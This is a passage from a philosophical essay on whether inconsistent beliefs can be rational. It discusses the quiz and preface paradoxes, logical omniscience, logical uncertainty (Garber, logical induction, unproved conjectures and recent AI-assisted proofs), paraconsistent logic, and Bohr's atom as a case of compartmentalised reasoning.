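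To explain Mabel's case, Smithies has to deny that evidence can mislead about what it supports. He holds that truths about evidential support, like truths of logic, are certain on anyone's evidence. So Miss Marple's remark gives Mabel no evidence that the clues point to the vicar. Worsnip calls this sort of view "wild", because it would make some of the most disputed claims in philosophy certain for everyone.

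Smithies tries to make it more palatable by distinguishing ideal from non-ideal rationality. Holmes and Watson share complicated evidence that incriminates the butler, but only Holmes can see that it does. By ideal standards, Watson should believe that the butler is guilty, because his evidence supports it. By non-ideal standards, he should suspend judgement, because he knows that he is bad at assessing evidence of this kind. Presumably it is also reasonable by non-ideal standards for Mabel to trust her great-aunt. Smithies denies that this brings back two separate demands, since the non-ideal standards are meant to help people follow their evidence as closely as they can.

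Smithies also questions whether consistency has any value when it doesn't come from following the evidence. Three detectives have evidence that is evenly balanced between murder and suicide. Amy suspends judgement, Beth believes it was murder and not suicide, and Carl believes that it was murder and also that it was suicide, although he knows it can't be both. Beth and Carl both go beyond their evidence, but Beth seems to be doing better. A dualist can say that at least her beliefs are consistent. Smithies suggests instead that she probably has better habits of reasoning and would have reached the right conclusion in an easier case. If her consistency were just a coincidence, Smithies thinks it would no longer be obvious that she is doing better than Carl.

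This is a good challenge to dualists, but Smithies doesn't show that evidence never supports an inconsistent set of all-or-nothing beliefs. On the preface and lottery paradoxes, he says we can preserve the constraints of logic as constraints on credences. A preface writer's credences can be coherent even if he is nearly certain of each claim in his book and doubts that they are all true. It doesn't follow that his *beliefs* have to be consistent.

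Worsnip discusses those beliefs directly. He agrees that the author shouldn't believe that the book has no errors, since that is very improbable. This leaves three possibilities:

- The author's evidence requires him to believe each claim and also to believe that there is an error. Following the evidence then conflicts with being consistent.
- His evidence permits all these beliefs without requiring them all. There is no conflict, because he can satisfy both demands by suspending judgement about whether there is an error. But consistency still prohibits a combination that the evidence allows.
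- His evidence prohibits him from believing that there is an error, however probable it is. Worsnip thinks that the only available explanation for this is that the belief would make the author inconsistent, so consistency would be limiting what evidence can support.

He concludes that consistency has a role of its own in all three. But Smith's normic theory offers a different explanation of the third, which is that an error would need explaining and a book without errors would not. (Worsnip couldn't accept this theory himself, because it lets the author believe that there are no errors.)

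Reductive evidentialists can also deny that anything is wrong with a large inconsistent set when the evidence supports each belief in it. Worsnip replies that this begs the question by assuming that only evidence matters. It partly does, but he assumes that consistency matters for large sets as well as small ones. The most convincing examples of irrational inconsistency are small, like the cook's three beliefs, and lack of evidence can explain what is wrong with those. Dualists need a reason to think that a set of 101 beliefs has the same fault.

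Worsnip is tempted by the second possibility. Anyone with many uncertain beliefs about different subjects is in much the same position as the author, so the first possibility would imply that nearly everyone is bound to be irrational. He is unsure whether wanting to avoid this result is a good enough reason to reject that possibility.

### Whether Anita faces a dilemma

People use the word "dilemma" for two situations. In a *strict dilemma*, every option is irrational, and none is the one to choose overall. In the other kind, one option is best, but choosing it still involves a loss. Smithies thinks Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must either join the French Resistance or stay with his mother, faces the second kind. On this view, the student should do whatever he has stronger reasons to do, although either choice means giving up something important.

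Some philosophers, such as Nick Hughes, accept that there are strict dilemmas about what to believe. Smithies objects that if rationality requires something, it must also permit it, and it can't permit something while requiring us not to do it. David Christensen avoids the problem by treating coherence and following the evidence as ideals that we must sometimes balance against each other. Smithies replies that if coherence can outweigh evidence, then evidence isn't the only reason for belief. That conclusion is a problem for evidentialists, but dualists could accept it.

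A reductive evidentialist who accepts the threshold view would say that Anita faces no dilemma. On this view, her evidence supports each of her answers and the quizmaster's report, so she can keep all 101 beliefs without fault. A reductive evidentialist who instead thinks that evidence never supports every member of an inconsistent set would say, as Smith does, that some of her beliefs are unsupported. Smithies can say that her credences are faultless if she gives each answer 0.99 and is nearly certain of the report, but this doesn't settle which all-or-nothing beliefs she should have.

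Anita's case is harder for Worsnip. If her evidence requires all 101 beliefs, she can't both follow it and be consistent. She doesn't have Mabel's excuse, because she knows exactly what position she is in. By Worsnip's reasoning about the preface, this would be a strict dilemma. If her evidence permits the beliefs but doesn't require them, she can escape by giving one up. In the preface case, the author can reasonably do this by suspending judgement about whether his book contains an error. But Anita would have to doubt a quizmaster who has marked her answers, or drop an answer at random, and neither seems rational.

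It is hard to believe that Anita is in a strict dilemma, because giving up all 100 answers seems much worse than keeping them. A dualist might therefore do better to say that her inconsistency is a real fault, but that the value of following her evidence outweighs it, so she should keep her answers.

Even the claim that inconsistency is a fault in itself needs some defence. Anita began with 100 consistent beliefs, one of which was false. The quizmaster, a reliable source, then told her that they were not all true. She believed this and kept her original 100 beliefs. If the claim is right, her beliefs became worse in one respect, although she made no new mistake and now knows more about the old one.

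## Whether there can be evidence about logic

Anita can see at once that her 101 beliefs cannot all be true. Other inconsistencies take more work to find. The woman with the dental appointment would have had to count the days to notice hers. In October 2026 computer scientists learned that a hypothesis many of them had accepted for nearly thirty years conflicts with the ordinary axioms of mathematics. Anyone who had believed both the hypothesis and the axioms had held inconsistent beliefs before anyone knew of the conflict.

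*Logical evidence* is anything that gives a person reason to accept a claim about what follows from what or what is consistent with what. The obvious example is a proof, but most people who accept a difficult theorem haven't read its proof and rely on a report that somebody has checked it. A track record can also count, since someone who usually finds a mistake in her long calculations has a reason to doubt today's.

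Ryan rules out inconsistent beliefs only when the believer knows that they are inconsistent, which suggests that people who lack evidence about the logic may keep such beliefs. Some philosophers reply that everyone always has justification for believing the truths of logic.

### Smithies on logical facts

Someone is *logically omniscient* if she is certain of every logical truth. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), Smithies argues that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience. On his view, each logical truth is itself a source of justification for believing it, so everyone always has justification to be certain of it, even if nobody has ever thought of it. Experience only helps or hinders people in using this justification. Working through a proof can help them, and learning of a reason to distrust their reasoning can hinder them.

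Smithies's argument covers only logic, but he thinks the same is true of arithmetic and other subjects where people can find the truth without observation. If he is right, the woman with the appointment was justified all along in being certain that her two beliefs conflict.

Daniel Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls it absurd to treat logical and empirical knowledge so differently. He thinks not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has. Foley similarly objects that if any gap in our logical knowledge makes us less than ideally rational, so should any gap in our empirical knowledge.

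Smithies answers by imagining a demon that deceives someone. If it deceives her about the world around her, she can still be perfectly rational. But if it makes contradictions seem true to her, and she believes them for that reason, she no longer seems rational.

This account is convincing for simple logic, but few people would think someone irrational for not knowing that a large number is prime. Smithies agrees that some logical ignorance is rational by ordinary, non-ideal standards, like those he applied to Watson. He can also explain why an ideally rational person needn't know how many volumes a library holds. On his view, logic is part of the rules for responding to evidence, while the number of volumes is something people need evidence about.

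Smithies's view of ideal rationality is coherent, but ordinary standards are the ones that matter for someone who has just found, or failed to find, a conflict in her beliefs. Smithies can agree that, by those standards, logical evidence affects what it is rational for her to believe.

### Doubts about one's own reasoning

Mattias Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that even the ideal is mistaken, because it can conflict with the requirement to proportion beliefs to the evidence. In an example he adapts from Christensen, Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, has written a correct proof of a logical truth, L. She then learns that before she wrote it, somebody slipped her a drug that has probably impaired her logical reasoning.

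Suppose the drug affects 80% of the people who take it, and that those it affects get such proofs right only half the time, while the others always get them right. Knowing only this, a colleague would give L a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If Dr. Smart stayed certain of L, she would be assuming, without independent reason, that the drug hadn't misled her. Staying certain therefore seems dogmatic. But if ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, any credence in L below 1 is less than ideally rational.

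Skipper thinks it makes no difference if Dr. Smart in fact never makes mistakes in logic. Her reliability is an empirical question, and she has strong, though misleading, evidence that she was unreliable on this occasion.

Smithies replies that having justification for a belief is different from holding the belief in a justified way. A baseball fan may have excellent evidence that his team will win but believe it out of wishful thinking, in which case he has justification but doesn't use it. Smithies thinks news of the drug prevents an ordinary logician from using her justification for L, so she should lose confidence. An ideal logician responds directly to the logical facts, so she can think, "My proof is probably flawed, but L is no doubt true."

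Skipper objects that this would require the ideal logician to regard herself as lucky, which seems irrational. He also argues that someone has justification for a belief only if they could, at least in principle, hold it in a justified way. The baseball fan could do so by attending to his evidence, but the ordinary logician can't, because the evidence about the drug prevents her however carefully she attends to it.

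Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, offers the ideal logician a better defence. He points out that L, as a logical truth, follows from everything, including the news about the drug. It would be strange if her evidence entailed L and also made L doubtful. He also thinks an ideally rational person wouldn't need a proof because, he writes, "Reasoning is a sign of cognitive imperfection." She would be certain of L because her credences are coherent, so doubts about her reasoning would give her no reason to doubt L.

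Schwarz may well be right about such a being, but people find out about complicated logical truths by reasoning or from reports. For them, evidence about the reliability of their reasoning is also evidence about logic, and it can mislead. If someone works out over three pages that five of her beliefs cannot all be true, and then learns that she has taken Dr. Smart's drug, she should become less confident that the five conflict. If she has good evidence for each belief, it seems reasonable to keep all five until she can check her work, even if the work was correct.

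### Misleading evidence about what rationality requires

Claire Field (2020), in *Anti-Exceptionalism About Requirements of Epistemic Rationality*, thinks evidence can also mislead people about rationality itself. In her example, a beginner takes a logic course from an enthusiastic *dialetheist*, who thinks some contradictions are true. The teacher presents the best arguments for this view and some weak ones against it, and the student comes to believe that rationality sometimes requires contradictory beliefs. Field supposes this belief is false. But an expert has vouched for it, and the student can't answer his arguments, so it is natural to say that the student's evidence supports a false belief about rationality.

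Smithies would deny this, because he thinks everyone has justification for the truth about such matters and no experience can defeat it. Field replies that experience can defeat a justification even if the justification doesn't come from experience. The student may have been justified in rejecting contradictions before the course, but it doesn't follow that the student still is after the lectures. She adds that Smithies's defence seems to need a sharp line between correct abstract reasoning, which doesn't count as experience, and mistaken abstract reasoning, which does. The two have a lot in common, and it is more plausible to treat them alike.

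Field doesn't think misleading evidence changes what rationality requires. If the student believes a contradiction after the lectures, they provide an excuse, but the belief is still irrational. Similarly, if the consistency principle were true, someone persuaded by Littlejohn's arguments would have an excuse, but not a justification, for keeping all her quiz answers.

Michael Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* defends the opposite view, the *fixed point thesis*, that mistakes about what rationality requires are mistakes of rationality. Titelbaum starts from the widely accepted claim that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. If evidence could make it rational to be wrong about what rationality requires, it would sometimes be rational to hold a belief while thinking it forbidden. The thesis seems to imply that either Ryan or Littlejohn is irrational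 about cases like Anita's, which is hard to believe, since both have thought carefully about the question. But Titelbaum's arguments would also allow a weaker thesis, limited to requirements that are obvious enough to the person concerned.

### Giving logical claims a probability

If people can be reasonably unsure about logic, it should be possible to describe how they learn about it. Standard probability theory cannot describe such learning. It divides a total probability of 1 among all the ways things could be, and a logical truth holds in all of them, so its probability is always 1.

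Titelbaum reaches the same result without numbers. It would be odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. In general, a person should be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. In standard logic every claim entails every logical truth, so a person should be at least as confident of a logical truth as of any other claim.

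Garber wanted to relax this requirement because it makes some scientific discoveries hard to understand. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1, and taking it into account again couldn't make the theory more probable. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that the theory *entails* the drift. He treats "A entails B" as a proposition in its own right, which can have a probability below 1 until somebody works it out.

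Suppose a physicist gives the theory a credence of 0.2. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it entails the drift if it is true, and a 0.3 chance if it is false. Her credence that it entails the drift is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42. When she learns that it does, her credence in the theory rises to 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43.

The same device can describe someone who discovers an inconsistency. Suppose she has two beliefs and hasn't worked out whether they conflict. She might divide her credence as follows:

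| | They conflict | They don't conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both are true | 0 | 0.82 |
| Only the first is true | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Only the second is true | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Neither is true | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The zero is there because Garber requires people to respect what "entails" means. If the first belief entails that the second is false, they can't both be true. Adding up the rows gives each belief a probability of 0.9. If she then learns that they conflict, only the left-hand column remains. It totals 0.05, so the probability of each belief falls to 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. She should then stop believing either one. Before she learned this, she could reasonably be confident of each, although they could never both have been true.

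Garber considers another approach, in which a person who learns that A entails B sets her credence in B given A to 1, then adjusts her other credences until all of them are coherent. He objects that this gives her very little guidance. In the example, she could restore coherence by giving up the first belief, the second or both. Harman made a similar point that logic can show that she must give up a belief, but not which one.

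Lacking logical evidence also lowers the number of members an inconsistent set must have for someone to rationally believe them all. The earlier result assumed she was certain that they couldn't all be true. If her credence in this is c, the probability that at least one member is false must be at least c, rather than 1, so the set needs more than c/(1 − t) members, where t is the threshold for belief. At a threshold of 0.95, a credence of 0.5 that the set is inconsistent lowers the minimum from 21 members to 11.

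Titelbaum points out that Garber weakens logical omniscience without removing it, since Garber's reasoners must still be certain of the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Relaxing omniscience also weakens other rules. If someone's credence in "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal" is only 0.95, she can be up to 0.05 more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. This looks like a defect in such an easy case, but it is what one would expect of a sensible person when the connection takes three pages to prove and she hasn't seen the proof.

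Other critics doubt that Garber has explained cases like Einstein's. Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach like Garber's can explain them, and that standard probability theory has a straightforward solution. David Kinney, in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, finds recent versions of the approach either unsound or poorly motivated. These objections mainly concern how old evidence supports new theories. Even if they succeed, people still learn logical facts, and a theory of credence needs a way to represent this.

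### Logical Induction

Garber's method doesn't settle how confident someone should be in a logical claim before she learns whether it is true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) addresses this question.

"Logical Induction" models credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7. A slow but reliable process works through the consequences of some axioms and announces what it has proved. Traders can use any strategy a computer could carry out reasonably quickly. The prices satisfy the paper's criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

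For example, take a series of claims, each that a particular distant digit of π, not yet calculated by anyone, is a 7. Standard probability requires a credence of 0 or 1 in each claim, because arithmetic already settles it. But suppose no quick method can predict these digits better than chance. If the market kept pricing the claims at 5 cents, a trader could keep buying shares. About one in ten would pay $1, so each share would be worth 10 cents on average, and the trader's profits would have no limit. To satisfy the criterion, the prices must settle at around 10 cents, which matches the probability of about 10% that a sensible person would give each claim.

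Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. They also show that the program's prices obey the laws of probability in the limit, and that it learns to give high prices to theorems that follow a recognizable pattern long before anyone proves them. At any given time, though, its credences can be incoherent. It may be too confident in each of several conflicting claims, as long as traders can't exploit this kind of mistake forever.

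This is a more realistic standard than logical omniscience, because it allows a thinker to be reasonably unsure about something that logic already settles. But the criterion concerns the long run and sets no deadline for correcting a given mistake, and the program in the paper is far too slow to use. The criterion therefore supports the idea that uncertainty about logic can be reasonable, but it doesn't show a person with conflicting beliefs what to do now.

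### What mathematicians believe without proof

Mathematicians often have strong opinions about claims nobody has proved. The best-known case is *P versus NP*, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts believe the answer is no (P ≠ NP).

In December 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on his blog, Computational Complexity, that he still believes this and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, but would be happy to be wrong about either. He had made the same forecast there in June, and the mathematical results that AI systems produced in the meantime didn't change his mind. They did affect Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, an article on the Romanian site Ziare.com, reports that Aaronson said in November that he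 thought for the first time that a solution might be near.

If P ≠ NP follows from the axioms of mathematics, a logically omniscient person would be certain that it does. Fortnow isn't certain, but it would be strange to criticize him for that, or to tell him to suspend judgement until he has a proof. He has logical evidence short of a proof, since people have looked for fast methods for decades without finding any.

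The strength of this evidence depends on what the searches could have found. Fortnow notes that P could turn out to equal NP because of an algorithm too slow to use. So failed searches are good evidence that there is no usable algorithm, but weaker evidence that there is none at all.

The history of multiplication shows how such evidence can mislead. The method taught in schools takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. According to the Turkish newspaper article *İlkokul matematiğini altüst eden 23 yaşındaki dahi!*, published by Yeni Akit, Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured in 1960 that no method could do better, and Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, disproved this within a week. To multiply 12 by 34, the school method uses four small multiplications. Karatsuba's method uses three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21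 leaves 10, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. With long numbers, repeating this trick saves a great deal of work.

In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps. For numbers with a million digits, that is roughly 20 million steps, compared with a trillion for long multiplication. Experts widely believed that no method could take fewer, but in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) records that very few people would have predicted this, and that the new method has no practical use. People looking for a faster way to multiply are unlikely to come across this sort of exception.

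Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the *exponential time hypothesis*. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which someone must set a row of switches to satisfy a list of rules, each involving three switches. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, and the hypothesis was, roughly, that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles must also grow exponentially. The Polish site Geekweek, in *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*, reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers had relied on it. Those that proved only "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" contain no error, but they are now much less interesting.

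Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, had long doubted a stronger version of the hypothesis. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, he gives a reasonable argument from analogy: similar problems had turned out to have faster solutions, so he saw no reason why this one shouldn't. He also says that whether the hypothesis is true hardly matters to him, because he gets good ideas by believing that it is false. Evidentialists wouldn't count the usefulness of that belief as a reason to think the hypothesis false, just as they wouldn't count the bonus from Feldman's imaginary boss as evidence.

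A researcher who accepts many unproved hypotheses is in much the same position as the author in the preface case. She has some evidence for each hypothesis, but she knows that experts have been wrong about similar ones before. If one of the hypotheses conflicts with the axioms, her beliefs are inconsistent even if she doesn't also believe that she has made a mistake.

It seems reasonable for her to hold these beliefs until somebody finds the conflict. The inconsistent set may be quite small, with only a few axioms and one false hypothesis, but she has little reason to think that it is inconsistent. Once somebody refutes the hypothesis, she should give it up. Unlike Anita, she can tell which belief to drop, because she has much better evidence for the axioms than for the hypothesis.

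A person can learn that a mathematical claim has been proved or refuted without reading the argument herself. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Ziare.com, the version for Lean, a program that checks proofs, has about 17.4 million lines. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library have verified it. Almost everyone who now believes the hypothesis relies on reports like these. Their evidence is partly about software and the people who run it, but it is surely good enough to justify their belief.

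### Evidence for choosing a logic

These examples are about what follows if we take the rules of logic for granted, but philosophers also disagree about the rules themselves. *Evidence in logic*, by Ben Martin and Ole Hjortland, is mainly about what could justify preferring one logical theory to another.

Martin and Hjortland reject two traditional accounts of how we know that logical principles are true. The first is that we simply see that some of them are true, by a kind of intellectual insight. They reply that nobody has explained what this insight is or why we should trust it. The second is that understanding a logical sentence is enough to show us that it is true. In response, they cite Timothy Williamson's argument that a competent English speaker could reject even "Some foxes are foxes" because of an unusual theory about truth. They conclude that the reasons for accepting a logical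 theory are much like the reasons for accepting theories in other subjects.

They also distinguish being justified in believing that a rule of logic is valid from being justified in reasoning by it. Anita can work out that at least one of her answers is wrong without any opinion about logical theories.

In the quiz, the preface case and the lottery, the evidence that matters is about what follows from what. Even a dialetheist, who thinks that a few strange sentences are both true and false, has no reason to think this of sentences about the capital of California. In practice, Anita has made a mistake according to all the rival theories.

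The choice of logic matters a great deal for the Liar paradox. If standard logic is right about the Liar sentence, the paradox's two assumptions, about meaning and truth, can't both be true, so at least one has a probability of one half or less. Someone who is unsure about the logic can be more confident in both. But to give each a credence of 0.9, she must be at least 80% confident that they don't conflict, and therefore that standard logic is wrong about the Liar sentence. Most people who are puzzled by the paradox are much less confident than that.

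## What can be done with an inconsistent set of beliefs

Suppose Anita keeps all 101 beliefs. She will want to draw conclusions from them. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every proposition, a rule called *explosion*. So if she may believe whatever follows from her beliefs, it seems she may believe anything.

The argument for explosion is short:

1. All of Anita's answers are right.
2. So either all of her answers are right or whales are fish.
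3. Not all of her answers are right.
4. So whales are fish.

Line 2 follows from line 1 because "p or q" is true whenever p is. Line 4 follows because line 3 rules out one of the two possibilities in line 2. People reason in both ways all the time, so it is not obvious where the argument goes wrong.

### Refusing to join beliefs together

Anita doesn't believe line 1. To reach it, she would have to join her 100 answers together, which Kyburg thought she had no general right to do. She can accept closure for single premises but reject it for multiple premises, since nothing absurd follows from any one of her beliefs. Priest likewise concludes from the preface case that people need not believe everything their rational beliefs jointly imply.

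But nearly all useful reasoning has more than one premise. If Anita believes that Sacramento is the capital of California and that the governor works in the capital, she should conclude that the governor works in Sacramento. She needs to make inferences like this, so she needs a rule about when she may combine her beliefs.

Pinto (1995), in *Inconsistency, Rationality and Relativism*, suggests that people are committed only to the conclusions of inferences they ought to accept. Mathematicians may refuse to accept a theorem until they see a proof, even if it follows from things they already believe. Similarly, nobody ought to accept an inference from demonstrably inconsistent premises, because at least one of them must be false.

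This blocks explosion, but Anita can still reach other bad conclusions. If she leaves out her answer about Sacramento, her remaining beliefs are consistent but imply that that answer is wrong. By leaving out a different answer each time, she could conclude that every one of her answers is wrong.

*Chunk and permeate II* (Brown and Priest, 2015) mentions a more cautious rule, which the logicians Schotch and Jennings developed. Anita would divide her beliefs into as few consistent groups as possible, which in her case is two. She would then accept a conclusion only if it follows from at least one group however she makes the division. She can't conclude that she is wrong about Sacramento, because she could put all the answers in one group and the report in the other, and neither group would imply it.

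She can conclude that at least two of any three answers are right, since two of the three are always in the same group, but not that two particular answers are both right, because some divisions put them in different groups. This restriction seems too strict, since any two of her answers have a 98% chance of both being right.

A rule that takes account of a person's confidence does better. Philosophers call a rule that connects logical consequence with what people should believe a *bridge principle*. *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?* (MacFarlane, 2017) discusses two that Hartry Field proposed. Under the simpler one, nobody should fully believe the premises of a valid argument without fully believing its conclusion. The preface case is a problem for this principle if an author can fully believe each claim in a book.

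Field's other principle is about credences. If a person's uncertainty about a premise is 1 minus her credence in it, her credence in the conclusion should be at least 1 minus the sum of her uncertainties about the premises. Suppose Anita has a credence of 0.99 in each answer and is certain of the report:

| Premises | Conclusion | Lowest credence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Both are right | 0.98 |
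| Five answers | All five are right | 0.95 |
| 99 answers and the report | The other answer is wrong | 0.01 |
| All 100 answers and the report | Anything at all | 0 |

If the threshold for belief is 0.95, she should believe that any five of her answers are all correct, but not that any six are. In the last row, the principle requires nothing of her. So explosion can be a good rule of logic without giving her any reason to believe that whales are fish.

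MacFarlane doubts that this principle is part of what "valid" means. Some philosophers count "It is raining, so it must be raining" as valid, but think that someone can be confident of the premise while giving the conclusion no credence. This is a problem for a general theory of validity, but not for Anita, since her reasoning doesn't depend on the word "must".

### Contradictions that might be true

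Priest also rejects explosion. Logics without this rule are called *paraconsistent*, and he points out that the rule is newer than people tend to assume. In Aristotle's logic, "Some men are mortals" and "No mortals are men" do not together imply that all men are men. The earliest defender of explosion Priest knows of is William of Soissons, a logician in twelfth-century Paris. Medieval logicians argued about it, and it became standard only after Boole, Frege and others promoted a new account of negation in the nineteenth century. This history makes it harder to treat explosion as obvious, though a rule discovered late can still be correct.

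In the paraconsistent logic that Priest describes, a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. Suppose p is both true and false, and q is only false. Then "p or q" is true because p is true, and "not-p" is true because p is also false, but q is not true. So the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4 can fail, because the truth of "not-p" no longer rules out the truth of p.

Priest thinks the Liar sentence is both true and false, and that it is rational to believe this. The simplest account of truth leads to this contradiction, and he argues that the consistent alternatives tend to be complicated and seem to run into new versions of the paradox. He accepts that inconsistency counts against a theory, since true contradictions are rare, but thinks simplicity and other virtues can outweigh it. If someone found a consistent theory without these problems, it might no longer be rational to believe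 the contradiction.

This differs from the preface case. The author thinks some claim in his book is false and not also true, and he would delete it if a reader pointed it out. Priest knows which sentence leads to the contradiction and accepts the contradiction anyway. As Marcin Tkaczyk explains, dialetheists think the world itself is inconsistent, and not only our accounts of it. Anita and the author don't have to believe anything so surprising, and neither does someone who uses a paraconsistent logic only to reason about inconsistent stories or records.

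Rejecting explosion creates a problem, because people often need to reach a conclusion by ruling out one of two possibilities. In *Free of Detachment*, Beall (2013) accepts that modus ponens also fails if "if A then B" means only "not-A or B". From A and "not-A or B", it follows only that either B is true or A is both true and false. Beall uses Harman's distinction between logic and reasoning to reply that we reject contradictions in ordinary matters, so we can still conclude B. This is a reasonable way to recover everyday inferences, though people will then reason about everyday subjects much as they would in standard logic.

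If Anita used all 101 beliefs as premises in Priest's logic, she couldn't conclude that whales are fish, but she could still conclude that at least one of her quiz answers is both true and false. That is nearly as absurd when the answers are about everyday subjects like capitals and wars. So she would have to avoid joining all her beliefs together even in this logic.

Beall's own view helps Anita even less. He thinks it is irrational to accept some claims while rejecting something they jointly imply, and Anita does this when she accepts each answer but rejects the claim that they are all right. Giving up explosion may be a good response to the Liar, but it doesn't solve the problem of the quiz.

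### How Bohr's atom kept conflicting assumptions apart

Harman advised people who can't easily repair an inconsistency to keep it from affecting the rest of their thinking. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom is a standard example of what this might involve.

Experiments had suggested that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus with electrons around it. According to classical electrodynamics, the theory of electricity and light that physicists then used, an orbiting electron should constantly give off light, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus. Bohr assumed instead that electrons can stay in certain orbits, called *stationary states*, without giving off light. An atom emits light only when an electron jumps from one of these orbits to a lower-energy one.

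In modern notation, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Ordinary mechanics relates the electron's speed to the size of its orbit, since electrical attraction keeps it moving in a circle.
2. The only orbits allowed are those where the electron's mass times its speed times the radius equals nh/2π. Here n is a whole number and h is Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency.
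3. Together these fix the energy of each orbit. The energy needed to pull the electron away from the nucleus is proportional to 1/n², so it is four times as great for the first orbit as for the second.
4. The energy lost in a jump, divided by h, is the frequency of the light. For a jump from orbit nᵢ to orbit n_f, the frequency is R × (1/n_f² − 1/nᵢ²), where R is a constant.

Using the measurements available in 1913, Bohr calculated R as 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, within about 6% of the 3.29 × 10¹⁵ obtained from observations of hydrogen's light. But those observations depended on how light behaves in instruments, and the only theory that explained this was classical electrodynamics, which rules out Bohr's orbits.

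Brown and Priest propose a method called *chunk and permeate*, which divides inconsistent assumptions like these into chunks that are each consistent. One chunk contains the stationary states and the rule about jumps, and a physicist uses it to calculate the frequencies of the light. The physicist then uses these results in a second chunk, which contains classical electrodynamics, to work out what the instruments should detect. The classical law that orbiting electrons give off light never passes back to the first chunk.

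The physicist has to carefully restrict what passes between the chunks. Suppose a chunk could receive any sentence that didn't contradict its contents. Bohr's chunk says that some orbiting electrons don't give off light, so it implies "Either some orbiting electrons don't give off light or hydrogen is green." This sentence is consistent with the classical chunk, so it could pass. But in the classical chunk all orbiting electrons give off light, so it would follow that hydrogen is green. The same steps would prove almost any other conclusion. So to keep the parts of an inconsistent theory separate, someone has to understand the subject well enough to decide which results are safe to share.

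Some philosophers doubt that Bohr's theory was inconsistent. *Bohr's Theory of the Atom* (Vickers 2008) argues that it became inconsistent only in 1917, when physicists added a principle about how the allowed orbits respond to slow changes. *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom* (Ghins 2012) concludes that the model is consistent. A later paper by Vickers, *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, suggests that the answer may depend on what one counts as part of "Bohr's theory". He thinks it is more useful to ask which claims conflict and how scientists used them or were committed to them.

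The history makes it hard to say what Bohr was committed to. Kragh (2013), in *The many faces of the Bohr atom*, explains that Bohr regarded the 1913 model as preliminary and immediately began changing it, so there was a series of models rather than one. Brown and Priest themselves say that nobody needed inconsistent beliefs to use classical electrodynamics in this way. Bohr, for instance, hoped that the quantum rules applied only to how light and matter interact, not to light itself.

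Bohr's atom is therefore a good example of how to get results from assumptions that would conflict if applied everywhere, but a poor example of rational inconsistent belief. Bohr also knew which law would cause trouble and where not to use it, whereas Anita has no idea which of her answers she should avoid combining with the others.

### When a person needs both sides of a conflict

Keeping conflicting beliefs apart may sometimes be a mistake. *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston, 2022) criticizes the view that people divide their beliefs into consistent *fragments* and use only one at a time. In an example that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, Andy thinks that a road runs east to west when he is on foot and north to south when he is on a train. He never notices the conflict because he never uses both beliefs at once.

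Johnston agrees that this can happen, but thinks it is sometimes better to reason with both beliefs. Suppose Joseph has resolved to give up smoking after several failed attempts. His failures support the belief that he will smoke again, but he also has control over what he does, and having made the resolution, he believes that he won't. He is considering an expensive bet with a friend that he can go a month without a cigarette. Johnston thinks Joseph should keep both beliefs and weigh the considerations behind them, because looking only at his past would ignore his ability to decide for himself, and looking only at his resolution would ignore good evidence.

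Forcing the beliefs into consistency could also damage a way of thinking that Joseph needs for other decisions. By contrast, if Johnston found conflicting figures while filling in a tax return, one of them would be a mistake, and Johnston would have to correct it before going on. Johnston accepts that someone in Joseph's position can't draw every inference that standard logic allows, and doubts that any general rule could specify which ones he may draw.

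The example gives good reason to use both kinds of evidence, but not to hold both beliefs. Joseph could consistently believe that he has often failed, that he has made a sincere resolution and that he is able to keep it. He could then give himself, say, a 40% chance of success. Johnston doubts that a credence would help Joseph decide, but Joseph needs one to judge a bet. At even odds he should refuse to bet on his success, unless making the bet would itself improve his chances enough.

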